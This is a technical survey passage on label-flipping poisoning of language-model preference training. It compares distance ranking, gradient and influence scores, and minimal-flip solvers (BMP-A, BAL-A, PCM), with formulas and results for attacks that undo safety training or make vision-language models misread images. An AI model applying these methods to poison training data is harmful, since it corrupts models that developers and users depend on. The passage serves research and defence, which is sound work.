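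No published study seems to have repeated rank-by-distance on a newer language model, so the evidence for language models still comes from LLaMA-7B, which dates from 2023. The closest later methods, the topic classifier in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* and the safety-feature ranking in *SAFER*, aim at topics or traits instead of single responses. The safety-feature ranking uses both responses in each comparison. A promotion attack could likewise compare both responses with the target, which would avoid wasting flips on pairs where the two are about equally close to it.

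## Do gradients, influence scores and bilevel optimisation choose better?

Ranking by distance assumes that a flip close to the target will help the target. A more direct method is to estimate how each flip would change the trained model and select the flips with the largest benefit. Gradients let an attacker make these estimates without retraining the model for every candidate flip. In published tests, gradient-based selection sometimes chose better than simpler rules, but the simpler rules often matched or beat it, even though gradients take account of both responses, the attacker's goal and the rest of the dataset.

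### Passing a gradient through the victim's training

A label is either flipped or not, so a gradient has no slope to follow. Wu and colleagues get around this by allowing partial flips. Let $a_i$ be the degree to which the attacker flips comparison $i$, from 0 for the original label to 1 for a complete reversal. A full flip adds the margin $m_i$ to the comparison's loss, so a partial flip adds a fraction of it, and the victim's training loss becomes

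$$L(\theta; a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(m_i(\theta)\big) + a_i\, m_i(\theta)\Big].$$

The attacker's goal must also change gradually with the scores for a gradient to be useful. The number of responses that the target outscores stays constant until the target overtakes another one, then jumps. Wu and colleagues replace this count with $U$, the target's score minus the average score of a sample of responses. A change that raises $U$ more can improve the target's rank less. Suppose the target scores 0 and its three rivals score 1, 2 and 9. Lowering the top rival's score to 3 raises $U$ by 2 but leaves the target in last place. Raising the target's score to 1.5 instead raises $U$ by only 1.5 but puts the target ahead of one rival.

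Ideally, training ends at parameters $\hat\theta$ where the gradient of the loss is zero. If the attacker increases $a_i$ slightly, the best parameters move to a new point where the gradient is zero again. The movement must therefore cancel the push from the partial flip:

$$H\,\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial a_i} + \frac{1}{n}\nabla_\theta m_i = 0.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which measures how strongly the data resist a change in each direction. Solving for the movement and multiplying by the gradient of $U$ gives the estimated benefit of flipping comparison $i$:

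$$s_i = \frac{\partial U}{\partial a_i} = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta U^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta m_i.$$

For a linear reward model, $\nabla_\theta m_i$ is the feature difference $d_i$, and the inverse Hessian adjusts for how much other data there is on each feature. In the earlier dataset, 900 comparisons tested clear writing (feature A) and 100 tested warnings (feature B). The formula predicts that flipping one agreeing comparison lowers that feature's weight by 0.012 for A and 0.111 for B. Refitting the model gives actual drops of 0.012 and 0.106.

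The formula also has a close connection to distance ranking. If the Hessian treats all directions alike, the score for a linear model is proportional to

$$\big(\phi(c) - \bar\phi\big)\cdot\big(\phi(y_l) - \phi(y_w)\big),$$

where $c$ is the target and $\bar\phi$ is the average of the sampled responses' features. Apart from the subtracted average, this is the gain from the basil example. The gradient therefore corrects the main weakness of distance ranking, which ignores the preferred response.

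Finally, the attacker has to turn partial flips into whole ones. The attacker doesn't know the random starting weights of the victim's network, so Wu and colleagues repeat the calculation from many random starts, average the results and flip the $B$ comparisons with the largest averages. They also prove that, with enough sampled responses, the best flips for the sample are nearly the best for new responses, but they don't prove that following the gradient finds those flips.

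### The influence score is a single step

An influence score comes from an older idea in statistics. It estimates how the trained model would respond if one example counted slightly more in training. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied it to reward models. For an outcome $U$ and a comparison with loss $\ell_i$, the score is

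$$I_i = -\nabla_\theta U^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i.$$

The only differences from $s_i$ are the factor $1/n$ and the last term, which is the gradient of the comparison's loss instead of its margin. An attacker who calculates $s_i$ once from the original labels and flips the top $B$ comparisons is ranking by an influence score for flips. A full bilevel method would move the labels part of the way, update the model and recalculate the scores. Wu and colleagues describe a sequence of such steps, but their pseudocode takes only one for each random start, so it is closer to an average of influence scores.

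The change in the last term matters to an attacker because the gradient of the loss, $-\sigma(-m_i)\nabla_\theta m_i$, is tiny for a comparison that the model has learned well. To a first approximation, flipping a comparison therefore has $1/\sigma(-m_i) = 1 + e^{m_i}$ times the effect of deleting it. This factor is 2 at a margin of 0, 21 at a margin of 3 and 149 at a margin of 5. An attacker who ranked flips by the ordinary influence score would overlook many well-learned comparisons whose reversal would have the largest effects. Dividing the score by $\sigma(-m_i)$ corrects this.

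The Hessian is a bigger obstacle. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Min and colleagues avoid building it. They train a small set of added parameters, 42 million in all, and use an approximation called DataInf:

$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(I - \frac{v_i v_i^{\top}}{\lambda + v_i^{\top}v_i}\right), \qquad v_i = \nabla_\theta \ell_i.$$

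Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. DataInf averages the inverses of simple matrices, one per comparison, instead of inverting their average. The results can differ considerably. For the numbers 1 and 3, the average of the inverses is 0.67, but the inverse of the average is 0.5.

Min and colleagues then compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes while approximately preserving the products between gradients. For 100,000 comparisons and a reward model built from Llama-3-8B, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds. An attacker who has the compressed gradients can therefore score the same comparisons for a different goal with little extra computation.

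One of their experiments, though meant to repair data, shows how flips chosen by influence can affect a model of this size. They took 15,000 comparisons about helpfulness and flipped 6.56% of the labels in favour of longer responses. They then calculated influence scores with a validation set in which the better response was concise, flipped the labels that hurt accuracy on that set the most, and retrained the reward model.

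| Training labels | Accuracy when the better response is concise | Accuracy when it is verbose |
|---|---:|---:|
| With added length bias | 49.93% | 44.93% |
| After flipping 3.28% by influence | 54.54% | 42.84% |
| After flipping 6.56% by influence | 59.37% | 40.78% |
| After flipping 9.84% by influence | 64.12% | 38.07% |
| Original labels, without the added bias | 58.53% | 41.82% |

The largest set of flips moved the model past the result for the original labels, so the scores did more than undo the bias the researchers had added. An attacker with a different validation set could push a model in a harmful direction in the same way. However, the dataset contained nearly a thousand labels that favoured length by design, which made useful flips unusually easy to find. The experiment also did not compare the scores with random flips or a simple length rule.

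### Gradients against distance ranking

Wu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between gradient methods and a simpler rule, distance ranking. For each task, they compared the best version of each at poison rates from 1% to 10%.

| Reward model | Promoting a target | Demoting a target |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | Gradients best, but nearly tied at rates of 1–5% | Gradients better at higher rates |
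| Atari games | Little difference | Distance better in nearly all cases |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | Distance clearly better | Distance clearly better |
| Amazon reviews, linear model | Gradients somewhat better | Gradients somewhat better |
| LLaMA-7B | Gradients not tested | Gradients not tested |

Gradients did best on the robots, where the inputs were short lists of numbers and the networks were small. In promotion attacks on the Hopper robot, the best method succeeded over 60% of the time at a poison rate of 5% and about 90% of the time at 10%. However, distance ranking did better than gradients when the attacker demoted a target for Hopper with only a few flips.

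Wu and colleagues couldn't use the exact inverse Hessian on larger inputs, so they tried three substitutes. The first was the conjugate gradient method, which solves the equation involving $H$ by repeated approximation without storing the matrix. One attack took about 12 hours from one random start on an Atari game and about 5 hours on the small Amazon dataset. Averaging ten random starts on an Atari game would take about five days if they ran one after another.

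The second substitute treated the embedding from a clean reward model as fixed features, ignoring that poisoned training would change the embedding. The third reduced the inputs to 20 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then attacked a small stand-in network. On the Atari games, the PCA version did significantly better than the learned embedding, although it used less information about the victim's model. Wu and colleagues found this surprising. With only 20 numbers per input, the attacker could at least solve the smaller problem accurately.

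These shortcuts make it hard to judge gradient methods in general from the table. For the Atari games and the neural network on Amazon data, distance ranking was compared with a gradient method that discarded most of the input or solved its equations poorly. But an attacker would face the same constraint, and distance ranking doesn't need these shortcuts.

The missing comparison on LLaMA-7B would be the most relevant to language models. The running times Min and colleagues report suggest that it is now computationally feasible, at least with approximate influence scores. Their flipping tests didn't include ranking by distance from a target, so it remains unclear whether that method or influence scores would choose better flips for a language model.

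### Projecting onto the average gradient

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested a different gradient method on DPO. They trained a model on the clean comparisons, calculated each comparison's gradient and averaged the gradients. They then poisoned the comparisons whose gradients had the largest projection onto that average. To save memory, they used only the gradients of a small set of added parameters and compressed them by random projection. The compressed gradients worked about as well as the uncompressed ones.

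Selection based on the average gradient beat random selection but did worse than selection by the DPO score (the implicit reward margin). The average gradient describes what training is doing overall, which may have little to do with the attacker's goal.

The dataset with features A and B shows the problem. Before training, the average feature difference is 0.72 units of A and 0.08 units of B, because far more comparisons test A. An agreeing comparison about A therefore has nine times the projection of one about B. An attacker who wanted the model to dislike warnings would use the whole budget on comparisons about clear writing.

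After training, the average gradient is even less useful. At the best-fitting weights, each of the 810 agreeing comparisons about A has a gradient of size 0.1, and each of the 90 disagreeing ones has a gradient of size 0.9 in the opposite direction. These gradients sum to zero, as do those for B. A real DPO run stops before this point, so some average gradient remains. But it reflects what the model has yet to learn, which is of little use to an attacker trying to undo safety training that has already taken effect.

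This may explain why the DPO score did better. Under log-linear DPO with plain gradient descent, the change in the parameters is the sum of all the training steps. The DPO score is proportional to the projection of a comparison's feature difference onto that sum, so it reflects all of training, while gradient projection reflects only the end. If the researchers used the full gradient of the DPO loss, gradient projection may have a second handicap, because that gradient includes the factor $\sigma(-m_i)$, which shrinks the gradients of the comparisons that the DPO score ranks highest.

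Pathmanathan and colleagues also combined the two methods by taking the 5% of comparisons with the highest DPO scores, then using gradient projection to choose a smaller set from these. The table gives the reward gap that the trigger caused in Mistral after five passes over the data. A larger gap means a stronger attack.

| Poison rate | Random selection | DPO score alone | DPO score, then gradient projection |
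|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 0.14 | 1.62 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 0.58 | 4.57 | 2.82 |
| 4% | 3.01 | 6.22 | 6.20 |

Adding gradient projection removed about two thirds of the effect at 0.5% and more than a third at 1%. The tie at 4% means little, because both methods chose four fifths of the same pool, so their selections must overlap by at least three quarters. There was no control that drew comparisons at random from the top 5%, so the loss at the lower rates could come from skipping the highest-scoring comparisons rather than from the projection itself.

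### Aiming at a chosen margin

A gradient method can avoid this problem by comparing each example with the gradient of the attacker's goal. *DPOison-VL* (October 2026) does this in its attack on image-and-text models. The attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer about one kind of image, such as calling a red traffic light green. The goal is to lower a target margin $T$, the average log-probability of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones, adjusted for length.

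The attacker adds comparisons whose prompts, responses and labels are all correct, and changes only the images, by amounts too small to notice easily. After optimising these changes for a pool of candidates, the attacker ranks the candidates by a preference displacement score:

$$\psi_i = -\lambda_i\,\nabla_\theta T^{\top} b_i, \qquad b_i = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x).$$

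In this formula $x$ includes the image, and $\lambda_i = \beta\sigma(-m_i)$ is the weight DPO gives the comparison. A high score means one training step on the comparison should lower the target margin a lot. All the weights are equal at the start of DPO, so the first ranking depends only on how well each comparison's gradient helps lower that margin. The score has the same form as an influence score without the inverse Hessian, so it takes much less computation.

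The ablation separates the benefit of selection from the benefit of changing the images. The table gives the percentage of 200 new test images for which Qwen3-VL-2B gave the attacker's answer, averaged over three training runs.

| Attack | Trump identified as Biden | Red car called blue | Red light called green |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random image changes | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Optimised changes, random selection | 74.2 | 59.5 | 91.8 |
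| Optimised changes, highest scores | 79.8 | 66.5 | 98.0 |
| Unchanged target images with flipped labels | 83.8 | 64.0 | 98.5 |

Selecting by score added between 5.6 and 7 percentage points, but most of the success came from optimising the images. The random control was hard to beat because the attacker had already optimised every candidate for the same goal. The budget also left limited room for selection. For the red car, a poison rate of 5% meant using about 614 of the 1,090 candidates, so even a random draw would include more than half of the best ones.

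The attack in the last row is the most relevant to label flipping. It used no gradients, only images of the target type with the preferred and rejected responses swapped, and it did better than the full attack on two of the three tasks. When an attacker can recognise the right comparisons by their subject, careful scoring may add little. The gradient attack's advantage in this experiment was stealth, because it left every label correct.

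An attacker could adapt the score to flips. Flipping a comparison shifts the DPO gradient by $\beta b_i$, whatever the comparison's weight, so the flips that lower the target margin most have the largest values of $\nabla_\theta T^{\top} b_i$. *DPOison-VL* doesn't test this version. The closest evidence from flipped labels is in *SAFER*, where flips ranked by safety features damaged safety more than flips ranked by margin.

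### Why the more principled method can lose

Converting partial flips to whole ones can undo much of the optimisation. Suppose the best partial attack flips 100 comparisons by 0.3 each, which shifts the gradient of a linear model as much as 30 full flips if they all push the same way. An attacker with a budget of ten must drop 90 of them. Some of the dropped flips may have cancelled side effects of the others, and the final step doesn't check whether the remaining ten still work well together. Wu and colleagues mention this relaxation, along with PCA, as a reason their gradient methods are still heuristics.

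The formula for $s_i$ also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the attacker knows which one. A linear reward model usually has one best set of weights, but a neural network can end up with many different sets. In the robot experiments, Wu and colleagues tried training a network first and calculating the gradient at its trained weights. Success fell almost to zero, probably because the flips suited that network rather than the victim's. On the linear Amazon model, the same variant did better than averaging over random starts, as one would expect if every training run leads to the same weights.

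Another difficulty with the neural network on the Amazon data may help explain why distance ranking did best there. Once a network fits every training label, as this one did, training can always reduce the loss further by making the scores more extreme. No finite weights minimise the loss, and the Hessian can be nearly impossible to invert. The linear model couldn't fit every label, so it met the assumptions much better.

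Even an accurate score may not stay accurate for long. *DPOison-VL* tested its predictions on the red-car task, and they closely matched the change in the target margin after one training step. The highest-scoring candidates also kept their lead over random and low-scoring ones through three passes over the data. But the scores of the selected comparisons fell during training, as the model absorbed what they had to teach. The theoretical guarantee weakens too. After $h$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, it takes the form

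$$T(\theta_h) \le T(\theta_0) - h\eta\,(A_0 - \varepsilon_h),$$

where $A_0$ measures how well the first training gradient serves the attacker, and the penalty $\varepsilon_h$ grows with the number of steps. Once the penalty exceeds $A_0$, the formula no longer promises any progress. For label flips there is an exception in log-linear DPO, where Yang and colleagues proved that the shift from each flip stays constant.

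Finally, scores for single flips can be inaccurate for a group of flips. The first flip lowers the weight on warnings by 0.111, so the influence formula predicts that 20 flips would bring it to zero, but it takes 40. As the weight approaches zero, the model becomes less certain about these comparisons and the loss becomes more curved, so each further flip moves the weight less.

Ranking comparisons once, by the effect of the first flip, can lead an attacker to choose the wrong set. Suppose 100 comparisons test warnings, with 90 agreeing labels, and another 100 test refusals, with 88. The attacker has 50 flips and wants to minimise the sum of the two weights. The first flip has slightly more effect in the warnings group, so a fixed ranking puts all 50 there. This lowers the sum by 2.60, whereas splitting the flips evenly lowers it by 3.04.

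Statisticians have studied a similar problem, in which the aim is to find the group of examples whose removal would change a model the most. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that choosing the highest influence scores can fail even in linear regression. One cause is that similar examples can hide each other's importance. If a dataset contains $c$ copies of an example, removing them all has

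$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one, where $h$ is the example's leverage, a measure of how much it can pull the fitted line towards itself. With two copies and a leverage of 0.4, removing both has six times the effect of removing one. Examples can also cancel, so that removing two changes the model less than removing one of them.

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives an example with five data points where removing three of them together flattens the fitted line, but the most influential single point isn't one of those three. A method that picks one point at a time therefore starts with the wrong point and can't undo that choice.

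These results only partly carry over to label flips. Removing an example removes both its label and its resistance to changes in the fitted weights, which is why the effect of removing several copies grows so quickly. A flipped comparison stays in the dataset, so it still provides that resistance. In ordinary linear regression, the fitted weights are a linear function of the labels, so the effects of changing several labels add up exactly. Preference training uses a logistic loss, so the effects don't add up exactly, as the example with warnings and refusals shows.

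Hu and colleagues found that recalculating the scores after each choice partly solves the problem, including in tests with neural networks. In the example, the attacker would move on to refusals once flips in the warnings group had lost some of their effect. But recalculating is slow. An attacker making 500 flips, with new scores after every 50, would need ten rounds of scoring. At the speed Min and colleagues report for 100,000 comparisons, that would take more than four and a half days, not counting the time to retrain the model between rounds.

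## What is the smallest set of flips that reaches a chosen target?

Influence scores go out of date as flips accumulate, but in log-linear DPO each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, regardless of the other flips. An attacker can therefore choose the whole set at once by finding flips whose vectors add up to the required shift. Yang and colleagues use this approach to search for the fewest flips that lead training to a chosen target policy. Kusaka and colleagues start from an existing attack and look for a smaller set of flips with the same result.

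### A target as a sum of vectors

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at the parameters $\theta^\dagger$. With the original labels, training would move the model away from that point, and the gradient of the loss there, $g^\dagger$, gives the direction and strength of the push. Training will settle at $\theta^\dagger$ only if the shifts from the flips cancel it:

$$\sum_{i\in A} v_i = -g^\dagger, \qquad v_i = \beta d_i.$$

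$A$ is again the set of flipped comparisons, and $d_i$ is the feature difference of comparison $i$. Yang and colleagues sum the loss over comparisons instead of averaging it, and they add a penalty for moving away from the reference parameters, which gives the loss a single minimum. Training therefore reaches the target exactly with any set of flips that satisfies the equation. If the sum in the equation misses by a distance $\varepsilon$, the trained parameters are within $\varepsilon/m$ of the target, where $m$ is the smallest curvature of the loss.

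In the earlier dataset of 1,000 comparisons, with $\beta = 1$ and no penalty, suppose the attacker wants a weight of 2.20 on clear writing, as before, and −0.41 on warnings. At those weights the clean gradient is 0 for clear writing and −50 for warnings, so the shifts must add up to $(0, 50)$. Flipping an agreeing comparison about warnings contributes $(0, 1)$, so the attacker needs 50 such flips.

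This is easy only because every vector in the dataset lies along one of two axes. In real data, each comparison mixes hundreds of features, and a flip that helps with one usually disturbs others. The search can be hard even with a single feature. Suppose flipping each of four comparisons would shift the gradient by 21, 34, 55 and 62, and the target is a total shift of 89. The solution is to flip the second and third, but the number of possible sets doubles with each added comparison. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard, so the general version with many features is at least as hard.

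NP-hardness describes only the worst case, though. When a dataset has many comparisons and few features, many sets of flips come close to the required sum, and an attacker who doesn't need an exact match may find one quickly.

The target may also be unreachable by any set of flips, because the attacker can use only the vectors already in the dataset. A target close to the cleanly trained model usually has a small $g^\dagger$, but even a small vector may point in a direction that no combination of flips can produce. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker can write a new pair of responses with any feature difference.

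### How few flips could be enough?

Yang and colleagues assume that every response's feature vector has a length of at most 1. The difference between two of them then has a length of at most 2, so no flip can shift the gradient by more than $2\beta$. Reaching the target exactly therefore takes at least

$$|A| \ge \frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

flips. If the attacker accepts a miss of $\varepsilon$, the bound falls to $(\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon)/(2\beta)$. In the warnings example it gives 25, half the true number, because the feature differences there have a length of 1 and the bound allows for 2.

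Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip, so cancelling a fixed $g^\dagger$ may take more flips. A developer can't rely on this for protection, because $\beta$ also multiplies every comparison's contribution to $g^\dagger$ and so largely cancels out of the bound, apart from the penalty term.

Since $g^\dagger$ is a sum over all the comparisons, doubling the dataset with similar data roughly doubles both $g^\dagger$ and the lower bound on the number of flips. So an attacker with a fixed target policy has to flip at least a certain share of the labels, however large the dataset is. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of the earlier theory, the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows in the same way.

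Two further results can prove that no set of $K$ flips comes within $\varepsilon$ of a given target, whatever method the attacker uses. One of them rules out every such set if

$$\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon > \sqrt{K}\,\|V\|,$$

where $V$ is the matrix whose columns are the shifts $v_i$. Its spectral norm $\|V\|$ is large when many shifts lie along the same line. The other certificate uses the limit that explained why repeated responses help an attacker. If the longest shift has length $b$ and no two shifts have a cosine similarity above $\mu$ in size, $K$ flips can't succeed when

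$$\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon > b\sqrt{K + \mu K(K-1)}.$$

Yang and colleagues call $\mu$ the coherence of the dataset. Two invented cases with $\varepsilon = 0$ show that neither certificate is always stronger. The first is the warnings example. In the second, a dataset has two identical comparisons testing each of 100 unrelated features, every shift has length 1, and the required sum has length 10.

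| Dataset | Minimum from $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ | Spectral norm rules out | Coherence rules out | Flips needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Warnings example | 25 | up to 2 | up to 49 | 50 |
| 100 features, two copies each | 5 | up to 49 | up to 9 | at least 50 |

In the warnings example, the spectral norm is 30 because 900 comparisons share the direction for clear writing. Those comparisons are useless to this attacker, but they still affect the certificate. In the other dataset, each shift has one exact copy, which raises the coherence to its maximum of 1 even though almost all the shifts are at right angles to one another.

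Even when a certificate doesn't apply, the attack may still be impossible. Each certificate also covers only one target, so a developer who wanted to rule out harmful models in general would have to specify which ones.

### Adding one flip at a time

The faster of Yang and colleagues' two solvers, Binary Matching Pursuit Attack (BMP-A), adapts a method from signal processing. It keeps track of the residual $r$, the part of the required sum that is still missing. At each step it chooses the unflipped comparison with the largest value of

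$$\frac{|\langle v_i, r\rangle|}{\|v_i\|},$$

which is the one whose shift lies most nearly along the same line as the residual. It subtracts that shift from the residual and repeats until the residual is small enough or the flip budget runs out.

Each step takes one pass through the dataset, so choosing 48,000 flips from 160,000 comparisons with 384 features would take about three trillion multiplications. That is a small workload for a single graphics card.

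The solver comes with a guarantee. If some set of $K$ flips reaches the target exactly and all the shifts have the same length, BMP-A finds that set whenever

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}.$$

The guarantee covers ten flips only if no two shifts in the dataset have a cosine similarity above 0.053 in absolute value. Differences in length make the condition stricter. Large preference datasets can't meet it for more than a handful of flips. With 160,000 vectors of 384 features, the Welch bound implies that the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two is at least 0.051, so the guarantee could cover ten flips at most. A single pair of exact copies in the dataset removes the guarantee entirely.

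If two comparisons are near-copies, flipping either one has almost the same effect, so an attacker loses very little by failing to identify the right one. The guarantee concerns finding one particular set, which is a stricter test than reaching the target.

The absolute value in the selection rule is a more practical weakness. Ordinary matching pursuit can give a vector a negative coefficient, so a vector pointing away from the residual is as useful as one pointing towards it. But a flip's shift can only be added, not subtracted. Suppose the residual is $(2, 0)$ and the remaining shifts are $(1, 0.5)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Their scores are 1.79 and 2, so the rule chooses $(-1, 0)$, which increases the residual to $(3, 0)$. The conditions of the guarantee rule out such a choice, but real datasets don't meet those conditions.

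### Searching a lattice

The other solver, Binary-Aware Lattice Attack (BAL-A), aims for the smallest set of flips. A lattice is the set of points reachable by adding whole-number multiples of given vectors. Good approximate algorithms exist for finding the lattice point closest to a target, and here the vectors would be the shifts. But the closest point might add one shift three times and subtract another, whereas an attacker can only add each shift at most once, by flipping its label. Closeness also doesn't reflect how many flips the attacker makes.

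BAL-A deals with both problems by giving each shift an extra coordinate of its own, of size $M$. For a list of whole-number coefficients $z$, the squared distance to the target becomes

$$\|Vz + g^\dagger\|^2 + M^2\|z\|^2.$$

When every coefficient is 0 or 1, $\|z\|^2$ is the number of flips, so each flip adds a penalty of $M^2$. Using a shift three times would add a penalty of $9M^2$.

Suppose three comparisons have shifts of $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the target requires a total shift of $(1,1)$. Flipping the first two reaches the target with a penalty of $2M^2$, and flipping only the third reaches it with a penalty of $M^2$. But if $M^2$ is greater than 2, flipping nothing has a lower penalty than either, because missing the target adds only 2 to the squared distance.

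The algorithm first applies Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) reduction, which describes the same lattice with shorter vectors that are closer to perpendicular. Babai's nearest-plane method then rounds the coefficients to whole numbers one at a time. Any coefficient below 0 is set to 0, and any above 1 is set to 1.

Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough $M$ keeps every coefficient of the best lattice point between −1 and 1, and that a small enough $M$ ensures that the set of flips with the lowest objective value is the true smallest set. These requirements can conflict, as they did in the test on real data, where the first guarantee needed an $M$ of at least 6.72 and the second an $M$ below about 1.32. They also prove that no single value works for every dataset. Calculating the upper limit requires checking all the smaller sets of flips, so an attacker couldn't use it to choose $M$ except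 in small problems.

Both guarantees describe the exact minimum, which LLL and Babai's method only approximate. In the worst case, the distance they find can be $\sqrt{n}\,2^{n/2}$ times the minimum with the usual settings, or about 240 million times for 50 comparisons. The method does far better in practice, but the reduction time grows quickly with $n$, and Yang and colleagues used it only on small sets.

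### Tests with a known answer

For their tests on real data, Yang and colleagues took 20,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) and represented each response with 768 features from DistilBERT. They trained a log-linear policy with DPO and calculated the shift from each flip. Then they took a small subset of the comparisons, randomly chose a few for the solvers to recover, and set the target to the sum of the shifts from flipping those few.

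With 50 comparisons and seven planted flips, BAL-A found nearly all of the flips as long as $M$ stayed below about 1.32. Recovery fell rapidly above that. The lower limit of 6.72 was far too cautious. On one such problem, both solvers found all seven flips, but BMP-A was about 5,000 times faster, taking 0.00014 seconds compared with 0.69 for BAL-A.

The larger test used 401 comparisons with ten planted flips and allowed BMP-A up to 15 choices. Yang and colleagues ran it 200 times on each of two subsets. They picked one subset at random, which gave a coherence of 0.81, and deliberately left similar comparisons out of the other, which gave a coherence of 0.26. BMP-A recovered more of the planted flips in the second subset and often brought the residual close to zero after about ten choices. In the random subset it made more mistakes as it went on, and late choices sometimes increased the residual.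 BMP-A worked well beyond the guaranteed range, which covered only one flip in the random subset and two in the other.

Yang and colleagues built each target from seven or ten shifts, so a solution of that size had to exist. An attacker who starts from a desired behaviour can't assume that such a small solution exists, so these results don't show how many flips a realistic goal would need.

The planted problems are also easier than their size suggests. Both subsets had fewer comparisons than features, so unless some of the shifts are redundant, the equation $Vx = -g^\dagger$ has at most one solution of any kind, and ordinary linear algebra finds it without a search. The same is true of the synthetic tests, which used 20 vectors of 64 numbers and 200 vectors of 200. In problems of this shape, almost no realistic target is an exact sum of flips. In a full preference dataset, comparisons usually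 outnumber features and many sets come close to the target. None of the planted tests covers that case.

Yang and colleagues also retrained the policy to check whether the flips had the intended effect. The policy trained on the solvers' flips was about 0.012 away from one trained on the planted flips. In the direct comparison, it was 0.224 away from a policy trained on clean labels, 19 times as far. However, the distance to the policy trained on the planted flips hardly changed when a high $M$ made BAL-A miss most of those flips. They explain that with so little data, different sets of flips can produce similar policies. If so, being close to the target doesn't show that the solver chose well.

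Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a comparison against random flips, the obvious control, or against a simpler rule such as ranking by the length of the feature difference. In those experiments, "random" refers to how the researchers drew the subsets and the planted flips.

In their later paper on defences, which builds on the same constant shift, Yang and colleagues partly filled this gap by running BMP-A on a target without a planted answer. The target was the mirror image of the cleanly trained policy on the other side of the reference model, so it reverses everything the model would have learned from the labels. Flipping every label always reaches this target. A smaller set also reaches it if the set's feature differences add up to $S$, the signed sum over the whole dataset. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, $S$ is $(720, 80)$ and the smallest such set has 800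 flips.

The flips BMP-A chose, which covered 30% of the dataset, moved the policy seven times as far from the clean one as random flips did. This is good evidence that the solver does much better than chance at a very high poison rate. It doesn't show how close the policy came to its target, or whether the advantage would hold at a 1% poison rate.

### Making an existing attack cheaper

Kusaka and colleagues take the flips from an existing attack, use the resulting model as the target, and look for a way to produce the same model with fewer flips. The target is always reachable, because the original flips reach it.

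With a linear reward model, two sets of flips that change the signed sum $S$ by the same amount produce the same trained weights, so an attacker can substitute one for the other. Suppose an attack flips two comparisons, one with a feature difference of $(1,0)$ and another with $(0,1)$. If the dataset contains an unflipped comparison with a difference of $(1,1)$, flipping that one instead has the same effect with one flip rather than two.

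To find the best exchange over the whole dataset, Kusaka and colleagues allow partial flips. If $a_i$ is 1 for the comparisons that the original attack flips and 0 for the rest, the new flips $f_i$ solve

$$\min_f \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i d_i = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i d_i, \qquad 0 \le f_i \le 1.$$

This is a linear programme, which standard software can solve efficiently, unlike the search for whole flips. The attacker then rounds each $f_i$ to 0 or 1. Kusaka and colleagues call this procedure Poisoning Cost Minimization (PCM), and it works on the output of any label-flipping attack.

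The exchange can fail when fractional flips are rounded to whole ones. If the unflipped comparison had a difference of $(2,2)$, the programme would flip half of it, but the attacker could only flip all of it, with twice the intended effect, or leave it unflipped, with no effect. When several annotators label each comparison, the attacker can get closer to a partial flip by reversing only some of their labels.

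How many flips an attacker can avoid depends on the number of comparisons per feature. Each feature adds one equation that the new flips must satisfy, and each comparison adds one unknown. If the features outnumber the comparisons, the original attack is normally the only solution. With many more comparisons than features, many different sets of flips produce the same sum.

Kusaka and colleagues express this as bounds on the minimum cost. They use the features to split the original attack's label changes into a part that affects the trained model and a part that doesn't. The minimum cost is at least the squared length of the effective part divided by its largest entry. Their upper bound combines the effective part with the original attack. For an attack made of whole flips, this bound is generally at least the original number of flips, so it doesn't guarantee that fewer would be enough. In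 tests on synthetic data, the sum of the sizes of the effective part's entries gave a good practical upper estimate, three to four times the lower bound.

Those tests used random features and an original attack that flipped 10% of the labels, either at random or with a version of RankPoison. PCM began to reduce the number of flips once comparisons outnumbered features by about five to one, and the reduction grew with the size of the dataset. Rounding did limited harm in large datasets. Even with one annotator per comparison, the new reward model's predictions differed from those of the original attack by about a tenth of the change that attack had caused.

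### Savings on RankPoison

On real data, Kusaka and colleagues applied PCM to the 5% of labels flipped in their RankPoison experiments with DPO. They took the features from each language model before preference training. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. The rows below are ordered by the number of comparisons per feature, and the last two columns give the average increase in answer length over a model trained on clean labels.

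| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Flips saved | Longer by, RankPoison | Longer by, after PCM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
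| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

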